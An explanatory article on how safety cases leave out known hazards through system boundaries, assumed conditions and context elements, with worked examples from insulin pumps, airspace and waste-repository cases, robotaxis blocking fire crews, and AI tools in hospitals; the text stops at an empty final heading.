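# How Safety Cases Exclude Known Hazards Through Scope, Boundaries and Assumptions

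## What a safety case is and why it needs limits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually produces it, and a regulator, customer or independent assessor reads it before letting the system into service. Safety cases have been written for reactors, railway signalling schemes and insulin pumps, and in the last few years for some AI models.

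The usual wording of the definition comes from Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Under that standard, a safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The case covers only that application and environment, so a case for driving a truck on British roads gives no grounds for driving the same truck across a desert.

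A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into three parts. The claim states the property at issue, the evidence consists of facts about the system's design, construction and testing, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough to establish the claim. Hardly any single test bears directly on "this system is safe", so authors split the top claim into sub-claims, and split those again, until each is narrow enough for a test report or a calculation to support. Most steps in the argument are inductive, meaning they give strong reasons but not proof, so a reader can accept all the evidence and still doubt the conclusion.

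British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links its development to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Engineers in rail, aviation, cars, medicine, oil and gas, and defence now write safety cases too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which takes a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies for advanced AI, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024. However, Feakins and colleagues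 think this work on AI departs a long way from the methods it borrows.

Having a safety case does not guarantee that it is a good one. A British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, concluded that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a careful one would have prevented the loss.

### Hazard, risk and the hazard log

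Hawkins teaches the method with a simplified example, a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The example is small enough to use to explain the basic terms.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, if an insulin pump delivers too much, the patient's blood sugar can fall below the safe minimum. This condition, called hypoglycaemia, is the hazard, and the harm is what it may cause, such as loss of consciousness.

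Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. According to ISO/IEC, the probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. An author can use any of these factors to argue that a risk is lower, with good evidence or very little.

Residual risk is what remains after all the protective measures. An alarm and a dose limit make hypoglycaemia less likely but not impossible, and the guide's premise is that every product keeps some residual risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how much is acceptable. For the pump, each risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, this means that the developers keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

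The hazard log is the running record of the hazards that people have identified, what they have done about each one, and its current status. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's project guide *Hazard Log* (2022), projects open the log at the earliest stage of a programme and keep it throughout the system's life. The log covers conceivable accidents as well as those that have already happened. The pump's log starts with three entries: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection.

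### An argument written out

Most authors who draw their arguments as diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its current form. The pump argument below illustrates all six core elements of GSN. Its goals, contexts and strategy follow Hawkins, and its assumption follows a sample in the GSN standard. The justification and solution were added for illustration.

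- Goal, a claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Context, which fixes how to read the claim: "infusion pump" means the model in a particular design document, "routine use" means use as the user's guide describes it, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard's risk is ALARP.
- Strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it: take each identified credible hazard in turn. A further context points to the hazard log for the list.
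- Assumption, a statement that the argument needs and does not support: the team has identified all credible hazards.
- Justification, the author's reason for thinking a step acceptable: the relevant guidance permits a hazard-by-hazard argument.
- Three further goals, one per entry in the log: the risk of hypoglycaemia is ALARP, and likewise for high blood sugar and for infection.
- Solution, a reference to an item of evidence: a fault tree for hypoglycaemia, which is a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause it.

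Sub-goals often include numbers. Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011) gives a sample argument for a control system with three hazards. The developers have eliminated the first. The argument claims that the yearly probability is below one in a million for the second and below one in a thousand for the third, which makes the residual risk explicit.

A GSN diagram has two kinds of arrow. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. A known hazard on the solid arrows gets its own claim, which the author must support with evidence, while a statement on a hollow arrow carries no such requirement. The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines an assumption as "intentionally unsubstantiated", although an author can build a separate argument for confidence in it.

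Contexts and assumptions also carry downwards. Once an author attaches one to a goal, it governs the entire argument beneath that goal, and nobody has to write it again. The words "routine use" appear once, at the top of the pump's case, and from there they qualify every claim about blood sugar and infection. A reader who turns straight to the fault tree could easily miss them. (What exactly a context element means was still under debate when Rushby reviewed the notation in 2015.)

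### Why every case needs limits

A complete safety analysis would have to consider every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong in each. Rushby calls these "potentially infinite spaces", which engineers must explore with finite resources. Even a short list of conditions can produce too many combinations to test. For example, twenty yes-or-no conditions might affect an insulin pump, such as whether the room is hot, the battery is low, the patient has a fever, or a child has been pressing the buttons. They combine in more than a million ways. Testing each combination for one hour would take about 120 years, without covering any conditions that vary by degree.

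So safety case authors have to choose what to examine. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for effort in proportion to the system's complexity and level of risk. A case for low-risk equipment may fill a few pages, while one for a nuclear licence has to be far longer.

Limits would be necessary even with unlimited resources, because nobody can test a claim that has no stated conditions. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pump is safe, and a patient comes to harm after wearing it in the bath. The patient's family say this proves the claim false, and the manufacturer replies that the claim never covered baths. Neither side can prove its reading, because the claim doesn't state which uses it covers. If the claim covers routine use, and the user's guide defines routine use, anyone can check whether that definition includes wearing the pump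 in water.

Stating the conditions of a safety argument also lets critics challenge them individually. Hawkins looks for ways the pump argument might fail. The design document may not match the pump as manufactured, users may modify the pump or depart from the user's guide, and the hazard log may be incomplete. Each objection challenges a particular context element and needs its own kind of reply. Doubts about the design document call for an argument about how it was written and reviewed. Tamper tests address the possibility that users modify the pump. Whether users follow the guide has to be checked through training records and audits of actual use, which will not exist until the pump is in service. The Safety-Critical Systems Club states more generally that claims "can only be asserted to be true in a specified context".

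The UK Ministry of Defence expects a safety case report to state clearly the case's boundaries, its assumptions and any limitations on use. Under its guidance, a safety case may also validly conclude that the system is not safe enough. That conclusion is possible only if the conditions are definite enough for the system to fail them.

Limiting a safety case has drawbacks. According to ISO/IEC, "safe" means protected only from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, but the public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards. Someone who hears the conclusion without its conditions will think that it covers more than it does. A team that has to reach the conclusion "acceptably safe" can either reduce a risk or narrow the claim to exclude it. The team has an incentive to narrow the claim, because this is often much less work and the finished argument may look just as tidy.

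### Hazards nobody identified, and hazards somebody excluded

The pump's log in Hawkins's example lists three hazards. It omits a fourth, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, which experience with earlier pumps had already revealed. The developers add this hazard to the log and write a new sub-claim about it. The omission also leads them to question how they compiled the log, so they argue separately that their search was thorough and set up a way for users to report new hazards.

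Now suppose that the team had entered the allergic reaction in the log and then closed the entry because the user's guide tells allergic patients not to wear the pump, so their wearing it would not be routine use. The diagram would show the same three sub-claims as it did when the log had no such entry, even though the team had known about the hazard and decided to leave it out.

That decision is an exclusion, which is any step that removes a known hazard from the argument without reducing it. The warning may reduce the risk by leading some patients to choose another treatment. If so, it is a protective measure like any other, and the team needs evidence that patients read it and know about their allergy before the pump touches their skin. By closing the entry, the team avoids having to produce that evidence.

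When analysts miss a hazard, the remedies are better methods, more experienced analysts and reports from the field. None of these helps with an excluded hazard, because it has already been identified. A reviewer needs to know who excluded it, why, and whether that reason still holds.

The UK Ministry of Defence treats excluding hazards as an ordinary part of keeping a hazard log. It tells projects to keep every hazard in the log, but they can close an entry by marking it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and recording the justification. If a hazard is another project's responsibility, the team passes the information to the person in charge there and records the transfer in its own log. Much of this is sensible. A pump manufacturer's safety case should not have to cover the hospital's wiring, and trying to cover everything would make the most important hazards harder to see.

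The log can contain a hazard that the argument leaves out. The pump's strategy covers only identified *credible* hazards, so once the team marks a hazard "not considered credible", the diagram contains no claim about it. The assumption that the team has identified all credible hazards remains true as worded. A reviewer with only the diagram could not tell that a hazard had been removed.

The two kinds of hazard can be hard to tell apart. People in the industry knew about allergic reactions, but the pump's own team may not have. The log has no entry for them, so it doesn't show whether the team overlooked them or knew about them and excluded them without recording it.

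Authors take known hazards out of safety cases in a fairly small number of ways:

- drawing the system boundary so that the source of the hazard lies outside it;
- setting a frequency below which events drop out of the analysis;
- stating an intended purpose and treating other uses as misuse;
- restricting the conditions of operation, such as the roads and weather in which an automated car may drive;
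- assuming that an operator or user will step in to prevent the harm;
- passing the hazard to another party, either as a condition of use or by dividing responsibility among several companies;
- leaving deliberate attack to a separate security analysis.

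## How a known hazard drops out of an argument

Most of these exclusions depend on an assumed condition. For example, the designers of an automated car assume that it stays on motorways in dry weather, or a pump manufacturer assumes that patients take the pump off before a bath. The safety case shows that harm is unlikely while the condition holds, but leaves out what happens when the condition fails.

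### The missing term

Call the condition A. The total probability of harm is then

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The part before the plus sign covers the time when A holds, and the part after it covers the time when A fails. A safety case that assumes A puts a limit on the part before the plus sign only. The other part is the missing term.

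Suppose engineers have shown that a machine's risk of causing harm is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in ten million, as long as condition A holds. But A fails in 1% of hours, and the risk in those hours is 10⁻³. The hours when A holds add about 10⁻⁷ to the overall hourly risk, and the hours when it fails, which the argument leaves out, add 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵. The total is therefore about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the claimed figure.

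About 99% of the risk in this example falls in the 1% of hours when A fails, which nobody analysed. Making the machine perfectly safe whenever A holds would reduce the total risk by only about 1%. To shrink the missing term to 10⁻⁷, the engineers would have to ensure that A fails in no more than one hour in 10,000. For a machine that runs day and night, that is less than one hour a year, compared with about 88 hours at the original rate.

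Every statement in such a safety case can be true. The figure of 10⁻⁷ is correct for the hours it covers, and the mistake is quoting it for all operating hours.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to catastrophic risk, but there A stands for "the argument is sound". Its example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million. Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone could get accurate values for those two inputs. Someone writing a safety case is often better placed, because the condition is written down and people can check how often it fails. For example, a manufacturer can ask patients whether they bathe with the pump on.

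The missing term can be small. If the excluded hours are those when the pump is switched off in a drawer, they are safer than the rest, and the claimed figure overstates the average risk. Ord and colleagues consider the similar objection that doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. They reply that when the claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The correction also matters much less for ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%. Safety cases for critical systems usually claim very low risks, so an unexamined condition can make the claimed figure far too low.

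Some recent methods for calculating confidence in a safety case deal with assumptions explicitly. They measure how strongly to believe a claim rather than the risk of harm, but the structure is the same. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats a goal with an assumption A attached as the claim "this goal holds, given A". The safety case's author can carry that condition up to every parent claim, or combine the claim with an estimate for when A is false. If there is little data on that situation, the paper advises choosing a pessimistic value and documenting it. An author who leaves that situation out of a risk estimate does the reverse, in effect setting its contribution to zero.

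Excluding part of the risk can raise the calculated confidence in an argument. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) work through an argument that deals with two hazards. They assign 60% of the risk to the first hazard alone, 30% to the second alone, and 10% to everything else, including both hazards at once. Their confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, so the weighted average is 90.5%. Dropping the "everything else" part and averaging over the other two would give about 91.7% for the same system. To guard against this, they require a separate claim that the parts are complete and do not overlap, and they multiply the average by their confidence in that claim.

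An author can also exclude a hazard by narrowing the definition of "harm" instead of the conditions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. One possible objection is that part of the argument considers only monetary harms. An attack that injured hospital patients would then not be counted, even if every stated condition held.

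### One note, three readings

A reader who can see the conditions can at least ask about the missing term. Goal Structuring Notation gives authors context elements in which to state them, but people read these elements in different ways. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, takes an example from the notation's own standard. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and attached to it is a context element that reads "Control System Definition". This could mean any of three things:

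- The author asserts that the system, as people actually operate it, matches the definition. This is a claim, and somebody has to check it.
- The author is identifying which system the argument is about. This is a clarification, and cannot be true or false.
- The author is pointing to a document where readers can find details. The effect on the argument is unclear, because a reader could look up anything in it.

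The standard in force at the time forbade authors to use context for information that supports a claim, so the note cannot be read as an assertion. Graydon found the other two readings plausible, and the official examples did not show which was correct.

Some of the notation's leading users had meanwhile adopted something close to the forbidden reading. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly, Graydon and colleagues proposed dividing a safety case into two linked arguments, which together they call an "assured safety argument". The safety argument deals with the hazards, and the confidence argument gives reasons to trust the safety argument. On their account, an author who attaches a context element implicitly asserts that it is appropriate and trustworthy. They mark each such link with a black square, called an assurance claim point, and the confidence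 argument has to justify the assertion made there.

Hawkins and colleagues use an earlier version of the insulin pump argument, with five hazards, as their example. One claim point is attached to the list of credible hazards, where the author must show that the list is complete and correct. Another is attached to the definition of "commanded" infusions, which are doses that the patient requests. Some pumps communicate over Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition may not make clear whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as commanded. If each half of the argument leaves that dose to the other, nobody analyses it.

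This method takes a lot of work. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to defend every assertion in a large safety argument, and suggest starting with those behind the most significant risk reductions. That is sensible for hazards the argument covers, but an excluded hazard has no risk reduction to defend, so it could easily come last under this rule.

Differences in how reviewers read a context note matter most when several people divide up a review. Graydon imagines one reviewer who thinks a note citing a hazard list only explains the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. A second reviewer, working on another part of the argument, reads the same note as a claim that the list is fit for purpose and assumes that a colleague has verified it. Neither checks the list, and the system may go into service with a significant hazard unaddressed. Because context applies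 to every sub-claim below it, the second reviewer may be relying on a note many pages away.

Similarly, one person may read a description of how people will operate the system as a limit on what the argument covers, while another reads it as an established fact about future use. The second person has in effect set P(A) to 1, though nobody has estimated it.

The word "credible" can hide a similar gap. The 2011 pump argument works only if its list contains every credible hazard, but the safety argument includes no goal to that effect. The omission is easy to miss because most readers will take "credible hazards" to mean all the hazards worth worrying about. "All identified hazards" describes the list more accurately, but the author still needs a claim about how well the hazards were identified.

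Graydon's remedy is to use context elements only to define terms. Each would take the form "X : Y", and readers would judge the argument as if Y replaced X wherever X appeared. Authors could not give a term two definitions in the same place or define it circularly, and they should avoid terms whose everyday meaning would mislead. Any statement that has to be true would go elsewhere, for example in a goal. In the reworked pump argument, "identified credible hazards" means the hazards listed in the hazard log. The argument also gains a new goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", which needs evidence just as the five hazard goals do.

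This proposal makes exclusions easier to see, but it cannot show that they are justified. For example, Graydon's new definition of "insulin pump" is the device in the design document "as shipped to wholesalers". This definition is clear, and it excludes anything a patient later does to the pump, which a reader can now notice and question.

Graydon acknowledged that few published examples were available to test the idea against, and that it would fail if people chose not to use it. In the 2021 edition of the standard, a context element can still hold either a reference or a statement. The Safety-Critical Systems Club added claim points as an extension to the core notation, so the standard has moved closer to the approach of Hawkins and colleagues than to Graydon's.

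### What reviewers have found in real cases

These problems matter more because reviewers do not reliably catch them. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested how often faulty reasoning appears in industrial safety cases. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation: a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and a preliminary study of a single safety case for the whole of its members' airspace. The third concerned a proposed radioactive waste repository in the Opalinus Clay, a Swiss rock formation.

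Two of the researchers read each case independently, noted every piece of reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

| Safety case | Part reviewed | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Agreed total | Of which omitted key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 1 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
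| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 2 |

The agreed totals count a fallacy once if both reviewers found it. They also leave out one Opalinus Clay passage that the reviewers later decided was sound.

The reviewers often disagreed. In the vertical separation case, only 4 of the 29 fallacies appear on both reviewers' lists. Part of the gap arose because the same weak inference recurred throughout the argument and one reviewer stopped marking it after the first few instances. But each reviewer also found two uses of misleading language, and they were not the same two. A single reviewer, even one trained in logic, would have missed many of the fallacies.

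The most common fault in the vertical separation case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For example, the case included four reasons to believe that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three were only that somebody had specified various aspects of the training.

Omitted evidence accounts for 5 of the 45 fallacies across the three cases. Two more, both in the whole-airspace study, are inferences from the safety of the parts to the safety of the whole. Greenwell and colleagues noticed that neither version of the argument dealt with interactions between regions, such as the handover of an aircraft from one controller to another. A handover could go wrong even if every region followed its own rules, so the regional arguments exclude that hazard, even if nobody intended them to.

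Both reviewers thought the Opalinus Clay case was the most convincing of the three. It claims that the clay is stable enough for the repository to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. It says that the choice of scenarios to analyse "remains a matter of expert judgment" and describes how a panel of experts made that choice. But even this case does not list the scenarios that experts proposed and the panel rejected, or give the reasons. Greenwell and colleagues recommend including some of these with the panel's rationale, because otherwise a critic can say that the panel rejected the wrong ones.

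The repository case also assumes that future people who disturb the site will have only present-day technology or "moderate developments thereof". Greenwell and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to avoid, though unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant. It is also hard to believe that the assumption will hold for ten million years. Better technology could raise or lower the risk, since people who can dig far deeper than we can may also be better at detecting buried waste. This effect is missing from the argument, and nobody can calculate it. The repository case states the assumption openly, which is probably the best it could do.

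The study's three hand-picked cases cannot show how common fallacies are in general, and both EUROCONTROL documents were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged the reasoning, not the systems, so a faulty argument here does not mean the airspace is unsafe. They also assumed that safety-case writers do not set out to deceive, and left malicious fallacies out of their list of 33. One entry on that list, "arguing from ignorance", bears directly on the word "credible". Their example is a writer who says that all credible hazards have been identified because there is no evidence of others. The statement becomes acceptable if the writer can point to a sufficiently exhaustive search.

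Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) looked beyond faulty logic in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. They collected defeaters, meaning anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in a safety case. They searched twenty years of literature but ended up with only six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own team's work on small drones. Many papers contained part of a safety case and did not mention defeaters.

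Defeaters, the reasons a claim in a safety case might not hold, fall into seven categories: logical fallacies, context, evidence, requirements, system structure, adversaries and uncertainty. Contextual defeaters are failures of assumptions. A claim that a drone's battery is adequate for its mission fails if the wind is stronger than expected, the pilot misjudges the length of the flight, or the battery monitor is set up wrongly. Exclusions also appear in other categories. For instance, the tests used to set a maximum safe wind speed may not have included turbulent wind.

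Gohar and colleagues do not say how often each kind of defeater occurs, and most of their examples concern drones, so their list is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. A follow-up based on 46 papers, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), proposes 16 things to document about defeaters, including the reasons for dismissing one and the risk that remains after any fix.

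### Four questions about any exclusion

None of these papers offers a general test for exclusions. The formula and the failures above suggest four questions, which apply whether a safety case excludes a hazard by drawing a boundary, setting a cutoff or relying on an operator.

Saying that the condition "rarely" fails is too vague, because the total risk depends on how often it fails. In the machine example, a failure rate of 1% gives a total risk of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, while a rate of 0.01% gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷. It also matters when the failures happen. A drone's battery assumption is most likely to fail in strong wind, when the pilot may need the most power to bring the drone home.

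Conditions differ in what enforces them. If a pump must not be used in the bath, a sensor that switches it off under water enforces that condition fairly well, provided the sensor works. A sentence in the user's guide depends on every patient reading and remembering it. Nothing enforces some conditions, such as the assumption about what technology people will have in the distant future, so the author has to defend them as predictions.

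Assigning a hazard to another party in a safety case reduces risk only if that party knows about the hazard, has the means to control it and has agreed to do so. In the airspace study, a handover between two regions could belong to either of them, and each could reasonably assume that the other had analysed it.

Even a well-enforced condition sometimes fails, and somebody has to add the risk from those failures to the total, along with the risk from the many rare events that may each look negligible. Suppose a pump manufacturer excludes water damage because hospital staff will keep the pump dry, and the hospital excludes it because the manufacturer has certified the pump. Both organisations can then report a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour while the patient faces a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour.

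## Technical and sociotechnical system boundaries

Analysts have to decide what the system is before they can list its hazards. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to flag chest X-rays that may show lung cancer. The system could be the trained model, the software product that contains it, or the whole radiology department. A boundary around the model or the product is technical because it encloses only hardware and software, while one around the department is sociotechnical because it also encloses people, procedures and management.

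A safety case treats causes outside the system boundary as part of the environment, and makes assumptions about them instead of analysing them. If the boundary encloses only the model, the radiologist is outside it, and "a radiologist checks every image" becomes an assumed condition of the argument. The risk from a night shift when nobody has time to check then belongs to the missing term, the part of the risk that arises when an assumed condition fails.

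Analysts do not count harms that fall outside the system boundary. Patients whom the tool flags go to the front of the queue for a follow-up scan, so other patients wait longer. If the analysts count harm only to patients whose X-rays the tool reads, they will miss the harm to a patient with a suspected kidney tumour whose scan is delayed. Checking the assumptions would not reveal this hazard, because it can occur even when they are all true.

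### One X-ray tool, three boundaries

Each wider boundary keeps the earlier hazards and adds new ones.

| Boundary | What lies inside | Hazards that enter | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, its inputs and its outputs | It misses a tumour, flags a healthy lung, or makes more errors for some groups of patients | The screen, the staff, the queue |
| Product | Also the interface, alert settings, data links and updates | A result goes to the wrong patient's record; a highlighted area misleads the reader; an update changes how often the tool raises an alert | How staff respond and how many scans the hospital can do |
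| Organisation | Also radiologists, managers, patients and bystanders | Radiologists follow wrong flags or stop noticing alerts; scan slots run out; nobody checks for declining accuracy; other patients wait longer | National screening policy, other hospitals |

Studies have documented the hazards in the bottom row. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) collects evidence on medical AI at each stage between a model's output and a patient's injury. In one randomised study of 457 clinicians, systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing clinicians image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. Other studies found that clinicians accept fewer alerts as alerts are repeated. A model used across the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time.

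A wider boundary also takes in safeguards, such as the radiologist who overrules a wrong flag, so it can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it.

Public documents on medical AI rarely list user error as a risk. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed onto the market. Manufacturers reported user error as a potential risk for only 30 of them, or 4.3%. They may have analysed it privately for the others, but an outside reader couldn't tell.

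### Robotaxis and fire crews

Driverless taxis in San Francisco are an example of harm that falls outside the boundary. Mission Local (2023) reported that by August 2023 the city's fire department had written about 55 reports of robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. Firefighters had filed most of them since May, on a form headed "Unusual Occurrence" that the department renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" in June. Koopman and Widen (2024) report in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that the count later rose to 74.

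Robotaxis often obstructed emergency crews without crashing. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) lists types of incident that include robotaxis stopping in the path of a fire engine, blocking the entrance to a fire station or driving into an emergency scene, as well as contact and near misses. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, explained in KUNC's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars* (2023) that a fire can double in size in a minute, so blocking a crew may lead to more harm to the people in the building.

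A definition of harm based on crashes excludes hazards that don't involve collisions. Koopman and Widen trace this gap to the wording of the industry's standards. In ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behavior", and harm means physical injury to people. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot select a next action is following its design, not malfunctioning, so the stop is not a hazard under this definition. A newer standard, ISO 21448, also covers design limitations, but Koopman and Widen think it is still based on the assumption that losses come mainly from crashes.

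None of the 55 incidents definitively led to an injury. Human drivers also block fire engines, so a fair comparison would need a count of those incidents too. The two companies, Cruise and Waymo, did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, so outsiders could not calculate a rate. In September, two members of Congress asked the federal road safety regulator to collect data on lane blockages and interference with emergency crews (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023).

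The day after Mission Local published the figure of 55, California's utilities regulator voted 3 to 1 to let both companies expand (Fortune, 2023). About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to hospital. Cruise then agreed to take half its San Francisco fleet off the road (Hetzner, 2023). One crash led to a fleet reduction that dozens of blocked fire crews had not brought about, though a permit vote and the response to an accident are different kinds of decision.

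### The case for wide boundaries

The engineer Nancy Leveson made the best-known argument for wide boundaries, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it depends on how the parts of a system interact and can't be established by inspecting them one at a time. Accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Analysts therefore have to include as much of a system's development, operation and management as they need to trace the paths to an accident. Leveson's models also include the regulators who approve designs.

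Kroll and colleagues give the example of a healthcare algorithm that helped decide which patients would receive extra care. It used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate medical need. Black patients in the US spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Better cost predictions would not have removed the hazard, which came from using cost to decide who needed care.

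Leveson's method for finding such hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. For each action in that structure, they ask whether it could be unsafe to take it, to omit it or to take it at the wrong time. Finally, they look for reasons these unsafe actions or omissions might happen.

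In the hospital, one action to examine is moving an unflagged X-ray to the back of the reading queue. If that X-ray shows a tumour, the move delays the diagnosis. The cause may be the model or a manager's target for clearing flagged images first. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies the method to AI, likewise warns that a loss can occur even when every component in a control loop works properly.

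*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a parallel argument about fairness research. It describes a "framing trap", which researchers fall into when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. The paper distinguishes three frames. In the algorithmic frame, researchers ask how well a model's outputs match the labels in its data. In the data frame, they also question the data and the labels. They include the people and institutions that act on the output only in the sociotechnical frame.

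Their example is a tool that advises judges on whether to release defendants before trial. The developer may guarantee that the racial disparity will stay below some limit if the court uses the recommended thresholds, but judges don't always follow the advice. Suppose the tool recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups. Judges overrule 10% of those recommendations for one group and 30% for the other, and never release anyone the tool recommends detaining. The release rates are then 63% and 49%, a gap of 14 percentage points that was not in the tool's recommendations.

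The same reasoning applies to safety, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, because the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email never receives. The model therefore can't reliably refuse to write phishing emails unless it refuses to write emails at all.

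Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for outputs that are wrong however people use them, such as sexual images of children. A developer can test for such outputs in the model alone. They also say their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and argues that people can design safety only into and across systems, "never solely into AI models".

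A safety case with a wide boundary still needs a technical argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places that argument inside a larger one that is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). The larger argument is balanced because it treats safety alongside other ethical concerns such as privacy and equity, integrated because it connects the social, ethical and technical parts, and grounded because it builds on established safety practice. In the hospital, evidence about missed tumours would support a claim about the model. That claim would support a wider claim about diagnosis in the department, which would also need evidence about staff and waiting times.

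### The case for narrow boundaries

Wide analyses take work and have no natural stopping point. Koopman and Widen, who want the industry to broaden its definition of safety, accept that analysing every hazard in the surrounding traffic system is usually beyond a robotaxi developer's scope and resources. They suggest turning outside harms into rules for the vehicle. For example, a robotaxi should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk its software calculates. The developer can test such a rule without modelling the fire department, but somebody has to know about the harm before they can write the rule.

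Narrow claims are also easier to test. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With definitions like these, a reviewer can run the system on patient records and count the hazardous recommendations. The claim "This hospital treats sepsis safely with AI" is much harder to check, and whether it is true could depend on which staff are on shift.

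Another argument is that responsibility should follow control. The maker of an X-ray tool can retrain the model but cannot hire radiologists, so it could not keep a claim about staffing true if its safety case included one. A narrow case at least makes clear who has to act when a claim fails. Narayanan and Kapoor also see the appeal of this, because if safety were a property of the model, companies would be liable when their guarantees failed and not otherwise. They think this convenience helps explain why the belief that safety is a model property has lasted.

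*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment. This is a good point about where to put a safeguard, but it doesn't settle where to measure the result. A hospital might find that retraining the model is the best way to reduce missed cancers, but still judge the change by how many patients receive a late diagnosis.

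A wide analysis is harder for general-purpose models because it needs a particular setting. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports that some people who work on machine learning, when shown STPA, doubted that it could work for a language model with no defined application. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) also warns that such models can be too complex for established methods, which assume a specific context. The developer of a general-purpose model may have to keep to a narrow safety case and leave the wider one to whoever deploys the model.

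### Joining narrow cases together

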